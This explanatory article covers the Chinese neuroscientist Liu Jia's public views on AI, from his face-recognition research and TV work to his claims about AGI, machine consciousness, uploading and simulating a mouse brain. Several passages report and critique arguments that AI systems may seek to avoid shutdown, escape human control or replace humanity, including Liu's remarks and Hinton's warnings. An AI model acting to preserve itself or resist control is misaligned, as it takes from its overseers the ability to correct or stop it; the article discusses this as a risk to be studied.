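# Liu Jia's public lectures and media appearances on AI in China

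## Who Liu Jia is and what he said about AI before ChatGPT

Liu Jia (刘嘉) is a Chinese cognitive neuroscientist who spent much of his career studying how people recognise faces. He chairs the Department of Psychological and Cognitive Sciences at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is a chief scientist at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源), a research institute that holds a large annual AI conference. He also lectures, gives interviews and writes about AI for a general Chinese audience. He says that machines will probably overtake people, that the way to build general AI is to learn from the brain, and that education has to change. He came to the first of these opinions late, and in the summer of 2022 he still ranked human intelligence above any other.

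### Training and posts

According to *刘嘉*, his Chinese-language staff page at Tsinghua University, Liu entered Peking University in 1990 to study psychology, with a minor in electronics and information systems. He stayed for a master's degree in cognitive psychology, then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1997. His doctoral supervisor was Nancy Kanwisher, the neuroscientist who described a patch of human visual cortex that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Liu finished his doctorate in 2002 and returned to China in 2003 to work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He was a professor at Beijing Normal University from 2005 to 2020, and spent a Fulbright year at MIT during that time. He has been at Tsinghua since 2020.

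Sources differ on some of these dates. The English page, Tsinghua University's *Jia Liu* (2021), gives 2003 for the doctorate and 2006 for the move to Beijing Normal. The earlier date for the doctorate is probably right, since it also appears in the Beijing Advanced Innovation Center for Future Education's *Learning Science Laboratory*, a page from his years at Beijing Normal. The English page also names him as a chief scientist of BAAI, but it is dated August 2021 and lists papers from 2023, so it is unclear when he took up that post. He was chairing the Tsinghua department by March 2025, when Tsinghua University's *What can psychology and brain science do for AI?* (2025) announced one of his lectures.

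The fullest account of how Liu's opinions on AI developed is a China Newsweek profile that survives as a NetEase reprint, *大学要么凋亡，要么革命，清华顶流教授这样说* ("Universities will either die off or go through a revolution, says star Tsinghua professor", 2026). Liu wrote his thesis on the cognitive and neural mechanisms of face recognition, at a time when even the most advanced machines recognised faces badly. Researchers in his field were trying to explain the human brain, using brain scans, genetics and psychophysics, which measures how perception changes as a stimulus changes. According to the profile, Liu believed in those years that AI would not surpass people.

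This is a memory printed some two decades later, but it fits what he was working on. His research interests at Beijing Normal covered the brain network for recognising objects, how genes and environment shape it, how it develops, and how it relates to IQ, but did not include AI.

### *The Brain*

Liu entered public life through television. In January 2014 Jiangsu Television launched *The Brain* (最强大脑), a Chinese version of a German talent show for people with unusual mental abilities. One contestant in the first season had to find a single changed tile in two walls of 2,500 Rubik's Cubes each. Another matched 32 pairs of identical twins from memory. Three judges each gave a feat up to 5 points for how hard it looked. If the contestant succeeded, a scientist on the panel rated its real difficulty from 1 to 10. The show multiplied the judges' total by the scientist's rating, and a contestant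 needed more than 80 out of a possible 150 to go through.

A programme like this needs someone who can judge how hard a mental task really is. According to Tsinghua University, Liu was its chief scientific adviser for the first six seasons, which ran until 2019; the magazine profile calls him a design adviser. Wei Kunlin, a psychologist at Peking University, did the scoring on screen in the first four seasons; Liu did not have that role.

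The fourth season, in 2017, set people against a machine. TechNode's *Baidu AI goes up against real humans* (2017) traces the idea to the year before, when a face recognition system from the payment company Alipay lost to Wang Yuheng, one of the show's stars, in an unrelated contest. The producers then invited the search company Baidu to enter Xiaodu, a small robot figure that publicly represented its AI system. Baidu chose to compete at recognising faces and voices. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, explained the choice in a video, saying that such puzzles are relatively easy for people, who have evolved to recognise faces, and very difficult for computers, which have to learn the skill from data. Meng quoted the video before the broadcast in *Baidu’s AI robot upstaged by Google’s AlphaGo in show down against humans*.

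In the episode of 6 January, Xiaodu beat the memory champion Wang Feng 3–2 at matching adults to their childhood photographs, a win that China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) also records. A week later it drew 1–1 with Sun Yiting at hearing people speak and then picking out their voices in a choir. On 20 January it beat Wang Yuheng 2–0 at finding three people in a line-up of thirty after watching surveillance video. At the end of the season, the judges named the human team and the robot joint winners.

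The contests were a weak test of AI. Each came down to a few answers in areas that Baidu had picked, and TechNode noted that Baidu was hoping to sell its face recognition to governments and businesses. Liu had written his thesis on face recognition when machines were still poor at it, and now a Chinese company's software could beat a memory champion at it on national television. It is unclear how much he had to do with choosing the robot's tasks.

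His other popular work in this period was more about psychology than AI. The staff page lists him as chief planner for the second season of *Challenge the Impossible* on the state broadcaster CCTV, and as the lecturer of a thirty-part introduction to psychology on Dedao, an app that sells audio courses. In 2026, twelve years after the first season of *The Brain*, China Newsweek still introduced him by his professorship, his post at BAAI and his work on that show.

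### Neural networks and general intelligence

Three ideas recur in everything Liu has since told the public about AI.

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. Engineers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for the task. They compare its answers with the right ones and repeatedly make small changes to the connection weights to reduce the error. A "deep" network has many layers of units, each feeding the next. Images are usually handled by a convolutional network, in which early layers scan the whole picture for small patterns such as edges and later layers combine them into larger ones. Because a network can simply memorise its training examples, researchers test it on examples not used in training.

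The design is partly based on the brain, and psychologists helped develop it. A neuroscientist and a logician described the first artificial neuron, and in the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, the first network that could learn. Liu emphasizes this history in NetEase's reprint, where he describes psychology as returning to AI rather than entering it for the first time. Artificial networks still resemble real nerve tissue only loosely. Brain-inspired AI tries to make the resemblance closer by modelling the units or wiring of an AI system on biological brains.

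Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Xiaodu, which matched faces and voices, was far from AGI, and so was the network Liu's team first used to compare machines and people.

### The face network

Deep neural networks took off in 2012, when one called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at sorting photographs into categories. Liu then began to extend his research from the brain to AI. According to China Newsweek, his turning point came when his team built a neural network and trained it to tell men's faces from women's. It reached 100% accuracy, but he was more surprised that it showed the same psychological phenomena as people, and he concluded at that moment that a new, silicon-based species had been born.

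The profile gives neither a title nor a date for this experiment. The closest match among his publications is *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2021), which came out much later than 2012, first as a preprint in 2020. Liu is the last of its four authors, and his Tsinghua staff page lists the paper, so this is the same Jia Liu.

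The team built its network from VGG-Face, which other researchers had already trained to identify 2,662 individuals from more than two million photographs. The team replaced the last layer, which had one unit for each of those people, with a layer of two units, male and female. They kept every other connection fixed and trained only the ones leading into the new layer, on 21,458 pictures of 52 people.

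The network then correctly classified all its training pictures and 666 other pictures of the same 52 people, which is presumably where the 100% in the retelling comes from. On 1,000 pictures of 24 people it had not seen before, it scored 98.6%, or 14 errors. That is still very good, and it is a better measure than the 100%, because a network can classify familiar people correctly by recognising who they are.

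The study was meant to test whether the network used the same information as people do, not how accurate it was. The researchers used reverse correlation, a method from psychology. They made an average face halfway between male and female and overlaid it with random visual noise, which made it look slightly more like a man in some versions and slightly more like a woman in others. The network classified 20,000 of these noisy faces, and sixteen students at Beijing Normal classified 1,000 each. Because the underlying face never changed, only the noise could have changed the answer. Averaging the noise from the "male" answers and subtracting it from the average for the "female" answers gives a picture of what the observer relied on.

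The network's picture and the students' picture correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all the agreement was in the coarse features of the face, with a correlation of 0.87 at the coarsest of five levels of detail and 0.11 at the finest. To check whether the two pictures carried information about sex, the researchers used each as a crude filter on 26,902 ordinary photographs. Both filters separated the men's and women's scores by about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for a scrambled version.

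Liu's claim of human-like psychology therefore has some basis, although "similar use of coarse facial information" describes the finding better than "the same psychological phenomena". The paper notes that face perception is highly specialised and that the result might not carry over to other abilities.

The popular version also leaves out the other half of the experiment, which weakens it. The team gave the same extra training to AlexNet, which had learned to sort objects into a thousand categories but not to tell people apart. AlexNet classified 89.3% of the new faces correctly, yet its picture bore no relation to the students' (a correlation of −0.04). A third network, with the same architecture as VGG-Face but trained on objects, as AlexNet was, also came out unlike people, so the network's design was not the reason. VGG-Face seems to have resembled the students because it had already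 been trained to identify individuals, which is what people do with faces all their lives. A machine can therefore succeed at a human task without doing it the way people do, and where it does work as people do, the likeness may come from the training that people chose for it. This finding is useful to psychologists, but it is hard to conclude from it that AI is a new species.

### Where he stood by mid-2022

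Song and colleagues drew a practical lesson that is relevant to Liu's later arguments. They used a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished an information-processing system's goal, its way of representing the problem, and its physical hardware. They saw two established routes to machine vision, one that copies the brain's circuits and one that ignores them and focuses only on the algorithm. As a middle course, they recommended finding out how people represent a problem and giving that representation to the machine. Because the representation is "relatively independent of implementation", they argued, an artificial system can use it without being built like a brain.

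Liu's laboratory put the case differently a year later. Tsinghua University's *AI of Brain & Cognition Center* (2022), dated January, describes the structures and functions of nervous systems as the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and as a natural source of ideas for the next generation of AI. This view treats the brain's structure itself as something to learn from. The two positions are compatible, because one may borrow representations in one project and wiring in another, but they encourage different kinds of research, and Liu later firmly favored structure.

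The laboratory also wanted to use AI to inform neuroscience. According to Tsinghua University's version of the statement, researchers could "re-run" evolution by changing the design of networks and the surroundings in which they learn, and see what gives rise to a human mind. The team took this approach in one of its 2021 papers, which reported that a network kept from all experience of faces, as no child could be, still developed a part specialised for them. Researchers can also study a network as they would a brain, by recording from single units or disabling some, according to the English staff page. These texts make only modest claims about AI's abilities, the strongest being that current systems can outperform people at "certain challenging tasks".

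The profile places only one public remark on the question in this period, and it is consistent with that restraint. China Newsweek reports that in June 2022 Liu said at BAAI's annual conference that humans were still the highest intelligence in the world. The conference was broadcast online from 31 May to 2 June, so he spoke on 1 or 2 June if the month is right. The magazine paraphrased the remark four years later and did not give the title of the talk.

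Liu's 2022 description of humans as the highest intelligence also fits a little awkwardly with the story of the face network. If the experiment had already convinced him that a silicon species existed, he evidently did not yet consider it very intelligent. The experiment may have impressed him at the time as a result about vision, and he may have come to see a species in it only after ChatGPT, released that November, changed his opinion of AI as a whole. In any case, his description ranked only what existed in 2022. It left open whether machines could one day overtake humans, whereas in the early 2000s he had believed they would not.

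## After ChatGPT: the "second cognitive revolution" and the future of humans, 2022 to 2024

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is an artificial neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Liu changed his mind about human supremacy at around the same time. According to NetEase's reprint of the China Newsweek profile, he had concluded by November that joining the brain to AI was the new direction of human evolution. The magazine presents ChatGPT as the turning point, but the dating is probably loose, since the chatbot came out on the last day of that month. Liu later said that humanity has had two cognitive revolutions, one 70,000 years ago and one now, and that AI will almost certainly surpass people in every respect.

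The profile gives no place or date for those later remarks. The best dated record of his thinking in these years is an interview from the end of September 2023. Niu Fulian (牛福莲) and Wang Qiang (王强), of the internet company Tencent's research institute, visited Liu at Tsinghua's Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence and wrote up the conversation for the institute's readers. The available text is a reprint on Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. The interviewers set out to record his main points, so some of the wording may be theirs. Liu warned them that anyone's predictions might turn out to be absurd, and he invited people to speculate and even talk nonsense together, in the hope of steering humanity towards a better future. He still stated several conclusions without hedging.

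### The two revolutions

Liu's argument starts with the Neanderthals, who shared the Earth with our species 70,000 to 100,000 years ago. He described them as taller and stronger than us, and asked why *Homo sapiens* replaced them. He said that human species had all made the same kinds of stone tools, only with increasing skill, until our ancestors began to make necklaces and carve patterns on stone and bone.

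He thinks the change came from a new form of reasoning, "if … and … then". For example, if an object has a hole, and someone has a string, then the string can go through the hole and hold the object. If a cloth has holes, and a pole goes through them, then a boat has a sail. In his telling, such rules led to deduction, which starts from a basic principle and works out what follows, and deduction led to the inventions that let *Homo sapiens* win. He called this the first cognitive revolution and ranked it far above the steam engine.

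Liu called the arrival of AGI the second cognitive revolution. He considered whether the atomic bomb qualified and decided it did not, because he thought only AGI would create an entirely new species, by a route unlike anything in 3.5 billion years of biological evolution. He called ChatGPT a spark, not AGI itself, but said that people who compared it to the launch of the iPhone were badly underrating it.

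The prehistory in this account is shaky. Neanderthals were stockier than early modern humans, but shorter. They also fixed stone points to wooden shafts with tar made from birch bark, which took several planned steps, so it is hard to argue that they lacked "if … and … then". The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that modern behaviour built up gradually in Africa over a much longer period. Neanderthals also survived for at least 30,000 years after the supposed breakthrough, interbreeding with our ancestors during that time, and disappeared only about 40,000 years ago.

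The computer scientist Li Deyi (2025) counts three revolutions: writing and education, the science and technology of the last 500 years, and now AI. In Li's third revolution, people and machines live and create together, whereas Liu's second introduces a rival species. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, rejects the idea of a rival species and treats AI as a small technical domain within the wider technology of automation, but still considers it dangerous. The word "species" is a metaphor, since companies design, copy and switch off today's models, but whether the word fits has little bearing on how much harm AI could do.

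### Size, and what remains to be done

Liu was confident about AGI because of emergence, the appearance of new abilities when a brain or a model passes a certain size. The human brain roughly tripled in volume over three million years. He told Niu and Wang that bigger brains made people better imitators. When one person worked out how to light a fire, others could learn it and the whole tribe benefited. Good imitators also found mates more easily. He said that imitation, not labour, created humanity, which contradicts a line by Friedrich Engels that Chinese pupils learn at school.

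He saw the same pattern in machines. OpenAI had put much of its effort into making models larger, and the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, made large models more efficient. He suggested that the essence of intelligence might come down to the word "big".

He immediately added that size is necessary for intelligence but doesn't guarantee it, just as a basketball coach looks for tall players but not every tall person plays well. Elephants and whales, for example, have larger brains than people. Brains also need knowledge, he said. A baby sent back 5,000 years would grow up no cleverer than the locals, while a modern adult would become their spiritual leader. Likewise, he argued, a huge model is useless without enough good text to learn from. Work by the British laboratory DeepMind supports this last point. In 2022 it trained a model called Chinchilla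 on more than four times as much text as its earlier Gopher, and Chinchilla performed better despite being a quarter of the size.

If size is only one requirement, making models bigger may not be enough. Yet Liu concluded that everything left to do was "only an engineering problem" and that no obstacle stood in the way. He based this on another analogy with evolution, arguing that once evolution had found the right direction, upright walking, brains grew at astonishing speed. He said AI had found its direction too, so AGI was only a moment away on the timescale of civilisation.

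The fossil record does not fit this well. Our ancestors walked upright for more than a million years while their brains stayed about as small as an ape's. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so if reaching a certain size had set off the first cognitive revolution, Neanderthals should have had one too. Brains had also reached modern size long before the date Liu gives. But their shape kept changing, and Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the brain reached its present rounded form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. That would suit a theory in which the brain's organisation matters more than its volume. Liu's story of the baby raises another possibility, that accumulated knowledge made the difference and the brain hardly changed.

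Several prominent researchers who spoke in China at the time thought progress in AI would take more than engineering. On 9 June 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, addressed the BAAI conference. According to the technology site PingWest (2023), LeCun said that machines had to reason and plan as well as learn. Existing systems, LeCun argued, took a roughly fixed number of computing steps to answer a question, so they could not think a hard problem through. The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2023) reported that a month later Dai Qionghai of Tsinghua told a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that computing power was the biggest bottleneck in AI, and predicted new algorithms that would draw on the brain. In June 2024 Zhang Yaqin, the head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院), estimated that AGI was 15 to 20 years away. Zhang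 thought that new methods might displace the Transformer within five years, and wanted algorithms a hundred times more efficient.

Liu's optimism has held up better than these contrasts suggest. From late 2024, developers trained language models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which largely removed the fixed limit LeCun had described. They did this without abandoning the Transformer, so the advance looks much like engineering. But Liu lost faith in the approach and later called his own attempt to follow it wildly wrong.

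### Machine consciousness

Liu said that he and other brain scientists were already arguing intensely about whether AGI would be conscious, and that he believed it would. He dated human self-awareness to about 40,000 years ago, when people began to bury their dead on a large scale, which he took as a sign that they had learned to distinguish body from soul. He offered two explanations of where consciousness came from. The first was that aliens might have supplied it, but that would not explain how the aliens became conscious. The second was that it arises by itself once a network is big enough, in which case a large enough AI model must become conscious too.

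Besides these two possibilities, consciousness might depend on particular circuits or on having a body to keep alive. The burials are also weak evidence, since graves at Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel are around 100,000 years old, and a creature can have experiences without any beliefs about death.

Liu cited integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, as support. In Liu's summary, neurons active together produce more information than the sum of what each produces alone. This is roughly right, but the theory is about how the parts of a system affect one another. It measures how much information the state of the whole system carries about its own past and future, and how much of that information would be lost if the system were cut at its weakest point. Adding parts does not necessarily increase this measure. The cerebellum holds about four fifths of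 the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it remain conscious. Tononi explains this by noting that the cerebellum consists of many small circuits that work separately.

The theory also leads to the opposite conclusion about computers. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that an ordinary digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. In their view, experience depends on the physical cause and effect inside the chips, which a bigger program does little to change.

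This theory is disputed, and in the month of the interview more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Liu does not have to rely on it, though. Many philosophers think that consciousness depends on what a system computes, whatever it is made of. On that view, a machine could be conscious if it performed the right computations, but nothing guarantees that a larger model will perform them. It is reasonable to worry about machine consciousness on this evidence, but Liu made the much stronger claim that it is inevitable.

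He found the prospect frightening. Unlike a nuclear bomb, he said, a conscious AI might want to protect itself and so escape human control. The danger is real, but it does not depend on consciousness. A chess program protects its king, though it presumably feels nothing. Any system that pursues a goal over time has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal. If so, humans could lose control of a machine well before anyone had reason to think it was conscious.

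It is also easy to make the reverse mistake of treating moving words as a sign of an inner life. A model that has learned from human poetry can write about remorse whether or not it feels any. According to NetEase's reprint, Liu once asked ChatGPT whether creating AGI was a fatal error, and it replied with a poem. The poem's speaker complains of having received reason without remorse, and promises to forgive humanity one day and surpass it. Liu was shaken and said he could not have written it himself.

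### Ants

Niu and Wang asked Liu whether AI might destroy humanity. He responded by asking whether people step on an ant when they see one. He thought most do not, and that we may matter even less to a future AI than ants do to us. Films about wars between people and machines portray the two sides as evenly matched. Liu thought there would be no war because the two sides would be too unequal.

He listed four advantages that AI has over people. Its computing power is unlimited, while the human brain cannot grow further because it already uses more energy than any other organ. Its storage is also unlimited. Its lifespan is unlimited because engineers can replace broken parts, whereas Einstein's abilities died with him. Finally, it can take in knowledge too complex for any human mind. He also expected research to turn to embodied intelligence, which perceives and acts in the physical world through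 a body such as a robot's. Human divers can reach about a hundred metres, but an AI with the right sensors could experience the sea at a thousand. He said AI will easily overtake people once it can gather knowledge for itself and use it to improve.

"Unlimited" is too strong, as Dai's remarks about computing power imply. The advantage in lifespan is the most convincing of the four, because a trained model is a file, and a copy can run on new machines when the old ones fail.

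Even if all four hold, they do not make people safe. Most of us would step around a single ant, but builders and farmers destroy whole nests without a thought. Stephen Hawking used ants to make the opposite point, saying that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project does not hate ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the valley. An AI taking land, electricity or metal for its own use could harm people in the same way.

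The comparison also conflicts with Liu's warning about self-preservation. People can switch off an AI, at least for now, which ants cannot do to us, so a system that wanted to protect itself would have good reason to pay attention to people. Liu could reply that this applies only until AI is far ahead, but that still leaves a period when AI could do great damage and people could threaten it.

### Uploading and cognitive identity

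Liu suggested that instead of fighting AI, people could upload their memories, personalities and feelings into it and so live for ever, with millions of people perhaps sharing one machine.

Liu used the ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced over time, to discuss whether the upload would be the same person. Our skin cells renew themselves about once a week, yet we remain ourselves. He explained this with what he calls cognitive identity, the idea that a person survives, whether in a body or a machine, as long as they still take themselves to be the same person. By this standard, he said, someone with schizophrenia has in a sense already died, and so has someone with Alzheimer's disease who has lost all memory and feeling.

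The remark about schizophrenia is wrong even by his own standard, since most people with the illness know who they are. The standard itself has a deeper problem. Suppose a machine scans a woman without hurting her and starts up a copy. Both now believe they are her, but they cannot be one person, because either could die while the other lived on. Such beliefs can also be false, as when a patient believes he is Napoleon.

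Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers Liu a way to resolve this problem. Parfit argued that a real chain of memory and character linking the earlier person to the later one matters more in survival than whether the two are strictly identical. The false Napoleon has no such chain, and the copied woman has two. On this view, an upload might give people most of what they want from staying alive.

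The upload would still have to be conscious. This is a problem for Liu because the theory he chose, integrated information theory, implies that an upload on an ordinary computer would have almost no experience, even if it talked like the dead person and insisted that it had survived. Chips with a different physical design might avoid this, but Liu did not raise the question.

### Civilisation without people

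Liu's broadest answer to the question about extinction was that humans are only passing through. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and the dinosaurs lasted far longer. He thought it would be sad if people lived on as they are now until the end of the universe, because their computing power is so limited that they are, to a degree, feeble-minded. With AI, he said, civilisation could travel thousands of light years. He compared civilisation to a person and the species that carries it to a car. Nobody grieves when the car breaks down and the person gets another. He said the "civilisations" of the dinosaurs and of anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen, ended in the same way and carried on in us.

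Neither example works. Dinosaurs left no civilisation for anyone to inherit, and anaerobic bacteria are still here, many of them in the human gut. The car comparison is more interesting because it is circular. The driver gets out unhurt and chooses the next car, but if AI replaced humanity, people would be scrapped like the old car. A conqueror may keep a city's libraries and go on teaching its mathematics, but this does not excuse killing the inhabitants. Likewise, the survival of civilisation would not by itself make it acceptable to replace the people who made it.

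Liu could have made a better argument. Every generation dies and hands its civilisation on to the next, and we do not call this a catastrophe. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children in *Mind Children* (1988). If people lived out their lives in peace or joined the machines by choice, and if the machines had good lives and kept what we value, the result might be closer to an inheritance than an extinction. This is a serious position, though some people would still object because they care about humanity itself and not only about what it has achieved.

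However, it depends on what the machines turn out to value. Parents pass on much of their outlook by raising their children, and AI developers would have to do something similar deliberately. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend is called alignment, and Liu did not mention it in the interview.

### Alignment, regulation and calls to pause

Others in his field were discussing alignment by then. In *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"*, Chao Liu (2023) wrote in June that the debate was in full swing and that researchers hoped to use alignment to prevent future catastrophe. Chao Liu, who is not known to be related to Liu Jia, worked in Liu Jia's former laboratory at Beijing Normal University. Liu Jia knew about the subject too, as his Tsinghua staff page lists a 2023 paper, written with two co-authors, whose title begins "Alignment is not sufficient".

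He did not discuss regulation either, although China's interim rules for generative AI services had come into force on 15 August, about six weeks before the interview. In an undated document, Zhang's institute, also at Tsinghua, called for compulsory registration, red lines that AI must not cross, and procedures for shutting systems down. Liu's thinking left little room for such measures. Talking about schools, he said that people can break the law but not the laws of physics, and that GPT was an expression of natural law. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that public discussion might change the future.

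He mentioned the calls to stop training larger models but neither supported nor opposed them. He guessed that some scientists had glimpsed how powerful these models could become, and that this power might be the emergence of consciousness. In the best-known appeal, an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It gave other reasons, warning of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation.

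Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning whose work Liu admires, started from much the same beliefs but reached a very different conclusion. Hinton spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Like Liu, he expected AI to become more intelligent than people, and he pointed out that digital minds can outlive their hardware and share what they learn far faster than people can. But he thought AI agents would try to stay switched on and gain more control because both would help them carry out their tasks.

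Hinton compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either get rid of it or make sure it never wants to kill its owner. He ruled out getting rid of AI because it is too useful and countries would not all agree to give it up. Instead, he called for an international network of institutes to study how to train AI not to want to take over. He argued that governments could share those methods while keeping secret how they make their systems more intelligent, since no country wants to lose control to a machine. Liu had hoped that a superior AI would take no interest in humans, but Hinton thought people needed to solve the problem of what it wants while they are still in control.

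## The argument that AGI needs the brain's design, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Liu thought that AI mainly had to keep growing. By the summer of 2026 he was sure that large language models would not lead to AGI, and that researchers would find the way to it by studying the brain. China Newsweek presents this as something he has always believed, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that only engineering remained.

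Liu's position changed gradually. On 27 March 2025 he lectured at Tsinghua University on what psychology and brain science can do for AI. In the abstract, which the university posted two days earlier, he still viewed existing technology favourably and listed the Transformer among the designs that research on the brain and mind had deeply inspired. He expected future AI to use precise models of real neurons, which he thought would make its reasoning more efficient.

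The claim about the Transformer is doubtful. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 were working on machine translation and wanted a network that trained faster. Its central operation, "attention", takes its name from psychology but does not copy any known brain circuit. If true, the claim would also weaken Liu's later argument that the Transformer's faults come from being unlike a brain.

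Two months later his department held a forum for doctoral students in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Tsinghua University's *Frontiers of Psychological Cognition in the AI Era* (2025) records that Liu gave a keynote there on computational neuroscience, mostly about how AI could change psychology. His colleague Kai Du gave a talk more directly about AGI, called "Beyond Brain Simulation, Toward Biological General Intelligence".

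### Calculators

According to NetEase's reprint of the August 2026 profile, Liu had struggled for some of the previous few years with the size of artificial networks. He considered building a large model on the Transformer but found the idea "wildly wrong". He had already left the brain-scanning research he had done since his doctorate, and he turned to studying people, then monkeys and finally mice.

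When the magazine's reporter visited in July, Liu wrote 32 × 56 × 83 on a sheet of paper and asked how quickly anyone could work it out. A calculator gives 148,736 at once, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. He then asked whether a great many calculators together would be intelligent. He thinks current AI is not essentially different from such a collection of calculators, and is still at the stage of solving olympiad maths problems.

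A single neuron is not intelligent, but 86 billion of them make a human brain. Liu relied on this kind of emergence in 2023, so he cannot now dismiss a system merely because its parts are simple. His better argument, which he gave to the magazine, is that intelligence requires particular structures as well as a large number of parameters (connection weights), and that the brain is the model for those structures.

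He also argued from evolution that dealing with the physical world is much harder than language or mathematics. Speech is at most 500,000 years old and writing about 6,000, whereas evolution took some 3.8 billion years to get from single cells to people. The argument assumes that harder abilities take longer to evolve. Moravec made a similar argument in *Mind Children*, and it helps to explain why computers mastered chess long before they could fold laundry. But evolutionary time is a poor measure of difficulty. Eyes and legs evolved separately in several groups of animals, while only one living species has full language, which could equally suggest that language is harder.

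The comparison with olympiad problems went out of date within weeks. In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on 8 September, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Unlike olympiad problems, whose setters already know the answers, this problem had no known solution.

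The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring what Liu says AI lacks, because it puts a system into unfamiliar game-like worlds where it must discover the rules. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026), which launched the test, reported that people could solve every world and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). OpenAI does not publish its designs in detail, but the T in GPT stands for Transformer. Liu could still object that these worlds exist only on a screen.

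Liu also complained that large models have no inner drive to keep growing. People, he said, know they will die and so want to leave something of value behind. This may be a real difference, but a system can learn without fearing death. And Liu had worried in 2023 about an AI that wanted to protect itself, so it is not obvious that he should want to build one.

### The digital mouse

Liu's own project is to simulate a mouse brain. His department opened a laboratory for this kind of work at Tsinghua in April 2025. The laboratory keeps dozens of mice under dim red light, which they cannot see, because they are most active in the dark.

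Liu wants to use calcium imaging recordings of mouse neurons to build a new kind of network, quite different from today's artificial ones. A researcher first replaces a small piece of a mouse's skull with a glass window, which lasts for three to six months. The mouse lives freely except during recordings, when the researcher can fix it to a stand under a microscope and watch its neurons flicker green. When a neuron fires, calcium rushes in and makes a fluorescent marker inside the cell glow more brightly.

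Liu described the mouse as the next step up from two simpler animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and he said researchers have already simulated it very completely. The fruit fly has about 150,000. The mouse has about 74 million, and he considers simulating it just within reach of current computing power.

The counts are about right, but he overstated the progress on the worm. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but it does not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. In 2024 a BAAI team that included Kai Du and the institute's chairman, Huang Tiejun, published one of the most detailed models so far. Their simulated worm zigzagged towards food as a real one does, but it had only 136 of a real worm's 302 neurons.

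Research on flies gives Liu better support. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes behaviour in an untrained simulation that uses the fly's wiring. If wiring alone can produce behaviour, evolution has stored useful skills in the brain's structure, as Liu believes. But a fly's reflexes are far from general intelligence.

A mouse's brain is much harder to record. Dai Qionghai's team, also at Tsinghua, has developed a one-gram wireless microscope that a mouse can wear while it explores. 魏 and 刘 (2026) report in Xinhua's *1克！中国造微型“脑探测器”如何“读懂大脑”？* that it records more than 8,500 neurons at once, 25 times as many as similar devices. That is only about one in every 8,700 of the mouse's neurons. Larger microscopes that require the mouse's head to be held still can record up to about a million, but mostly near the surface of the brain and at a slower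 rate.

Recording every neuron would not be enough either, because different circuits can produce the same activity. To tell these circuits apart, researchers need to know the wiring or disturb the circuit and see what changes. In 2025 the American MICrONS project published both activity and wiring for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, a tiny fraction of the brain.

A model that only predicts what a mouse will do is much easier to build. According to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), the San Francisco company Exin connected a live mouse to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 for three nights. Claude chose pictures and sounds for the mouse, predicted its reaction, compared the prediction with its brain waves and movements, and corrected its model of the mouse. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night. The predictions improved each night, though the company's chief executive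 said single reactions and new kinds of stimulus were still hard to predict. Such a "digital twin" could be useful without containing realistic neurons, so it would not give Liu the network design he is looking for.

If Liu's project succeeded completely, it would show that the brain's design is one way to get a mouse's abilities. But no simulation of a brain could establish his claim that the brain's design is the only way to get AGI.

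### Neurons, feedback and parallel processing

Liu gave more technical reasons on a podcast. According to the available record, a listener's undated summary in English, he said that Transformers' neurons are too simple and that the models lack long-range feedback and cannot process information in parallel. The exact figures and wording may not be his.

An artificial unit simply adds up its inputs, whereas a real neuron receives them along branching fibres called dendrites. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that the branches differ in their distance from the cell body, in how their inputs cluster and in their electrical properties. Liu said that one biological neuron has as much computing power as five to eight layers of a deep network.

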